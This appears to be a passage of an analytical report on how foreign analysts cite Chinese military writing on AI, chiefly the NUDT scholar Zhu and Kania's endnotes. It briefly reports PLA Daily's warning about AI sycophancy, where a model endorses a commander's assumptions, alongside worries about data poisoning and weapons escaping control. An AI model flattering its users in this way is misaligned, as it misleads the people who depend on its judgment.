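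### Data, reliability and escalation

In May 2020 the PLA Daily printed *管控好智能化风险*, a short article in which Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei described five kinds of risk. They were writing under their own names, so the list is not an official one:

- **Competition:** States may field unreliable systems because none dares to fall behind, a prisoner's dilemma.
- **Reliability:** Several AI systems on one battlefield may conflict, and an enemy can poison their data.
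- **Autonomy:** Machines that quickly find targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, leave the other side little time to respond, which tempts each side to strike first.
- **Diversification:** Cheap unmanned forces lower the cost of starting a war, and an enemy may mistake a scouting drone for an attacking one.
- **Proliferation:** AI is mostly software, so governments will find it hard to keep from terrorists.

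For CSET's broader study of the years 2020 to 2022, Sam Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or using it. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. The articles describe problems with collecting and managing military data, making high-end sensors, keeping communications open in intense fighting, and testing systems properly. Some authors feared that untrustworthy AI would hit civilians or friendly forces, or escalate a war. Because Bresnick selected these articles for their discussion of obstacles, they are better evidence of what the worries are than of how widely the PLA shares them.

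Bresnick also treats recommendations as signs of perceived weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. By that rule, when Zhu calls for China to make its own advanced chips and algorithmic frameworks, he is admitting that China still relies too much on foreign ones.

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with intelligentization. The use for AI they covered most often was decision-making (40 articles), followed by unmanned weapons (27), cognitive domain operations (14) and battlefield awareness (10).

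The risks in these articles include weapons that escape control, biased training data, unintended first strikes, and fighting that moves faster than political leaders can decide. The most specific objection concerns data. Machine learning often needs labelled examples, but intercepted messages and reconnaissance data arrive without labels, and the enemy mixes in decoys. Methods that work for speech recognition or internet data may therefore fail in war.

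Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers well and is betting on AI anyway. Some PLA writers argue that larger models can gain abilities that smaller ones lacked, as they think ChatGPT did, and that new forms of war may make old problems irrelevant. They compare these problems to the horse manure in London's streets, which stopped being a problem when cars replaced horses. Takagi counts the articles on each use of AI but not those that give warnings, so the study cannot show how the balance between hope and caution changed after the period Bresnick covered.

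A newer worry is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that in June the PLA Daily called for action against this "severe threat". One of Zhu's main reasons for using AI is to counter groupthink, but a sycophantic model would reinforce it by endorsing a commander's assumptions. Zhang and Meng are more optimistic about reliability. They expect algorithms to rate incoming data and remove the noise, using clues such as anomalies, but a good decoy produces no anomaly.

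Zhu's views on reliability are close to the mainstream. Zhu warns of hidden bias and unpredictable interactions, and these lists include similar concerns. Zhu gives much less attention to the PLA's own data and sensors, which worried the writers Bresnick studied. The 2025 article addresses escalation mainly by proposing talks with the United States and Europe. Xu and Yang go further by explaining how speed itself could push a state to fire first.

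### Other voices at NUDT

In *military AI key to future wars*, Shi Haiming describes AI as a cluster of technologies that will upgrade the entire military chain. Zhu would probably agree, but so would most of the writers in Iida's survey. The digest's more specific predictions, including joint human-machine decisions and intelligent weapons as a major force, come from the Party newspaper Study Times, not from Shi. Its call to "overtake on the bend", a driving metaphor that Zhu also uses, comes from Study Times too. CSET quotes the same metaphor from Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, so it is not unique to NUDT.

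NUDT scholars share no visible position beyond this general optimism. Those who published in China Military Science wrote with colleagues from another university and stayed closer to decision support than Zhu did. A common position would also have to include the views of engineers such as Liu Zhong, who works on command systems, where designers must specify which decisions the software may make.

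## How foreign analysts have cited Zhu

The only confirmed foreign citations of Zhu's work on AI and war are in *Battlefield Singularity*, which Kania wrote in 2017 as a fellow of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She used Chinese news reports, government plans, academic articles and technical publications, and intended the report as a baseline for later research. At least three of her more than 270 endnotes cite the January 2017 PLA Daily article by Zhu, Wang Jingling and Li Daguang, but she does not name Zhu in the passages these notes support.

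### What Kania took from the article

The table also includes note 75, in which Kania credits an article with the same title and date to Li alone.

| Note | Claim in Kania's text | Whose view Kania presents it as | Authors in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Data is the strategic resource of the information age | "Prominent PLA strategists" | Zhu, Wang, Li |
| 75 | Military AI could include unmanned weapons, support for command decisions and the extension of human abilities | "PLA academics and officers" | Li |
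| 194 | Automatically combining data from many sensors could give a clearer picture of the battlefield | Nobody's in particular; she states it as a possibility | Zhu, Wang, Li |
| 237 | AI in command aims at superiority in information and decision-making | The PLA's, as its objective | Zhu, Wang, Li |

Note 57 is fair evidence that three scholars held this view of data. It is weaker evidence about PLA strategists in general, because it cites only one article, which all three signed. It does not show that the idea was Zhu's own, or that it affected what the PLA bought. Kania adds that many people saw China's mass of data as an advantage in AI, so the three scholars may have been repeating a common view. The forecast of China's share of the world's data, in the sentence before, comes from a different source.

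Kania relies more heavily on the article in note 237. The accompanying paragraph opens with the priorities of the PLA's highest levels and cites the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department, which had called for AI in the joint command system. She then gives the objective of "these efforts", citing only the article by Zhu, Wang and Li. The three scholars can explain what they think AI in command is for, but they do not set the department's goals. The claim is probably true, since any headquarters wants better information and faster decisions than its enemy, but the department's own article would have been a better source.

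The idea in note 194 is the easiest to connect with Zhu, who wrote about data fusion again in 2025 as sole author. Kania cautions that the PLA might struggle to combine its data because its services and offices keep theirs in separate systems.

Early in her report, Kania warns that "the PLA" does not stand for a single opinion, that the PLA seemed to have no formal AI strategy, and that technical and command officers probably disagreed. When she mentions a military expert group on unmanned systems, she says she has seen only one source for it. She gives no such warning beside the claims from the January article, and anyone who quotes one of those sentences alone also leaves out her general caution.

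### Who wrote the article?

Kania's notes do not establish who wrote the article. In the entries that name Zhu, she credits PLA Daily but links to China.com.cn, a state news portal, while in the entry that names only Li, she links to Xinhua. She seems to have found the text on two websites that reprint articles from elsewhere. All three entries with Zhu's name omit the first character of the Chinese title, 人, which note 75 includes. Kania probably copied one entry twice, so the three notes count as one record of the byline.

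Two different articles with the same title on the same day would be an odd coincidence, so there was probably one article by three people, and either Xinhua's copy or Kania's note left out two of them. Zhu's name comes first in the longer byline, as the main contributor's often does, but Li could have written such a piece alone. He was a professor at the National Defense University who had written books on space warfare, and PLA Daily published another of his articles, on unmanned combat, on 21 February 2017. The newspaper's own page for 23 January would be the best evidence of who wrote the article.

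Who wrote the January article affects the date and origin of the views. If Li was the only author, Zhu's earliest known text on AI and war is the China Daily article of June 2017, and the January article gives the views of a professor at the university that trains senior officers, not of anyone at NUDT. If all three wrote it, "Zhu, Wang and Li argued" is accurate, but "Zhu argued" overstates his role. Whoever wrote it, the article does not justify writing "the PLA believes".

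### Later studies

No later foreign study is confirmed to cite Zhu, possibly in part because Zhu's known articles, from 2017 and 2025, fall outside the samples Takagi, Bresnick and Lim used. Iida cites *Battlefield Singularity* and, in the Japanese version of the paper, calls Kania's work pioneering. The January article may therefore have reached some readers through Kania without Zhu's name.

The 2021 CNA study by Pollpeter and Kerrigan uses the same kind of evidence. They describe a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy as the PLA's own concept, and base their account on articles by writers from the People's Republic. Some of those writers may speak for the PLA and others only for themselves, so each claim should be attributed to its author and outlet. RAND (2026), the American research organisation, used PLA publications and statements to assess the direction, scope and difficulties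 of the PLA's AI programme as of mid-2025. Zhu's 2025 article is hard to classify among such sources because Zhu works for the PLA but the journal is civilian. An analyst who searched only military outlets would miss this article, which is Zhu's longest text on the subject.

A textbook that a military university issues under its own name, such as the one Mayer treats as doctrine, is closer to doctrine than a signed newspaper article is, though even the textbook is not an order to the troops.

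### How analysts weigh Chinese military writing

Foreign analysts usually start with an author's post when deciding how much attention the author deserves. In one note, Kania explains why Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang deserves attention. Xiao was vice president of the National Defense University, had edited its 2015 *Science of Military Strategy*, and in August 2014 spoke at a Politburo study session that Xi chaired. Kania takes the invitation to speak as a sign that Xiao's views had high-level attention and perhaps support. There is no comparable sign of high-level attention to Zhu's views.

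An institution's standing is a less reliable guide to how authoritative a text is. In a 2020 report for Brookings, Kania lists NUDT with AMS and the National Defense University among the PLA's "authoritative institutions". That is reasonable for NUDT as a centre of military technology, but it does not make an article by one of its scholars a statement of strategy.

Analysts also consider whom a text was written for. The China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College translated Zhang Long's *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the newspaper People's Navy. The translator explains that it belonged to a series meant to teach naval personnel about intelligent warfare and the implications of Xi's 2022 call for unmanned intelligent combat forces. The article is good evidence of what the navy wanted its sailors to learn. When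 a missile designer told China Daily that future cruise missiles would have a very high level of AI, Kania concluded that the claim was meant to reach a Western audience because it appeared in English. Zhu's June 2017 article also appeared in China Daily and should be read with the same caution.

Evidence is also stronger when it recurs across texts, especially if an analyst can check it in another way. Kania judged that the PLA was deeply interested in Deep Green, DARPA's decision-support project, because several PLA academics had written about it. A National Defense University academic then asked her about the project directly, which strengthened the case. She inferred that Chinese researchers could try to build something comparable, but she did not claim that they had.

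Zhu and Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi both use the driving metaphor 弯道超车, but someone comparing only the English texts could miss this because translations differ. Kania renders Liu's phrase as "change paradigms" and explains the literal meaning in a footnote. CSET translates it as overtaking "on the curve", the wording in the English version of Zhu's 2025 article. The phrase is common enough that Lee titled a study of Chinese defence AI *Overtaking on the Curve?*, written for a project funded through the German armed forces.

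Tenders and patents are a different kind of evidence, since a tender shows that an office wants to buy something and a patent shows that someone has worked out an idea far enough to claim it. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) cited two dozen such documents, which showed the Chinese military trying to build drones that recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. One patent filing came from Beihang University, which was using the Chinese AI model DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions against small drones and light aircraft. These documents have weaknesses too, and Reuters could not verify researchers' claims about a planning task that they said would have taken a conventional team 48 hours. Still, a purchase request is better evidence of what the PLA wants than an essay on the future of war.

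### Zhu's two articles as evidence

By these tests, the January 2017 article is better evidence about the PLA than about Zhu. Zhu ran a research centre at NUDT, a respectable post that does not set policy. The outlet, PLA Daily, matters more because the Central Military Commission controls it. Publication shows that the editors found the argument acceptable, but not that any commander had adopted it.

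According to Kania's notes, PLA media published at least four other pieces on related themes between 12 January and 21 February 2017. Yuan Yi of AMS asked whether AI would command future wars. Yang Xueshan, a former senior official in the industry ministry, called intelligentization the core of informatization. Chen Yufei and Xia Wenjun described the quiet arrival of intelligentized warfare, and Li wrote on unmanned combat. AlphaGo most likely prompted the coverage that winter. Together, these articles strengthen the evidence of a wider interest in the PLA, but they also make it harder to identify what Zhu contributed.

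The 2025 article is the better source for Zhu's own views because Zhu is its only author. It is less useful as a guide to what the PLA thinks, since much of it is not about the armed forces.

Both are still arguably evidence about the PLA. Zhu works inside the military system, alongside engineers who build the kind of software the articles discuss. Kania cites Chinese media reports that Liu Zhong's team at NUDT had been working since 2006 to put more AI into command systems, and that by December 2015 some units had a new system on at least an experimental basis. An NUDT patent from September 2016 describes how one operator could control several drones. Zhu does not write about these projects, but they make it less likely that the articles are idle speculation. Published arguments also show what the PLA allows its scholars to discuss. Kania doubted that the PLA had any consensus on taking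 people out of combat decisions, and found it noteworthy that its thinkers could raise the possibility in public.

The first argument against reading Zhu as a guide to Chinese plans is that Zhu relies on foreign examples. In the 2024 interview, Zhu told Guo about a Ukrainian system, described by a conference delegate, that quickly finds a target and assigns the nearest weapon to attack it. Zhu called this "dispatch-style" combat (派单式作战), using the term for how a delivery app assigns orders to drivers. This is a vivid but second-hand description of how Ukraine fights, and it includes nothing about Chinese plans. An American analyst who reads Zhu on Project Convergence could similarly mistake a Chinese summary of the US Army's programme for a Chinese programme.

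The foreign examples still have some value. Kania found that PLA thinking on AI drew heavily on American defence projects, and a scholar's choice of projects can show which American capabilities Chinese readers fear or want to match. To show that the PLA is copying one of these capabilities, an analyst needs a Chinese budget line, tender, exercise or unit, and Zhu names none in his 2025 article.

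Open publication is also selective. Kania expected that some research left no public trace, and without technical details she could not judge how advanced the reported systems were. Her clearest example is the PLA's 61st Research Institute, which had a leading part in developing the integrated command platform. She found its activities relatively opaque and suggested this might be because of limits on publishing sensitive research. If she is right, the people who know most about AI in Chinese command systems are among the least free to write about it, and foreign analysts will go on citing scholars like Zhu partly because they can publish their work.
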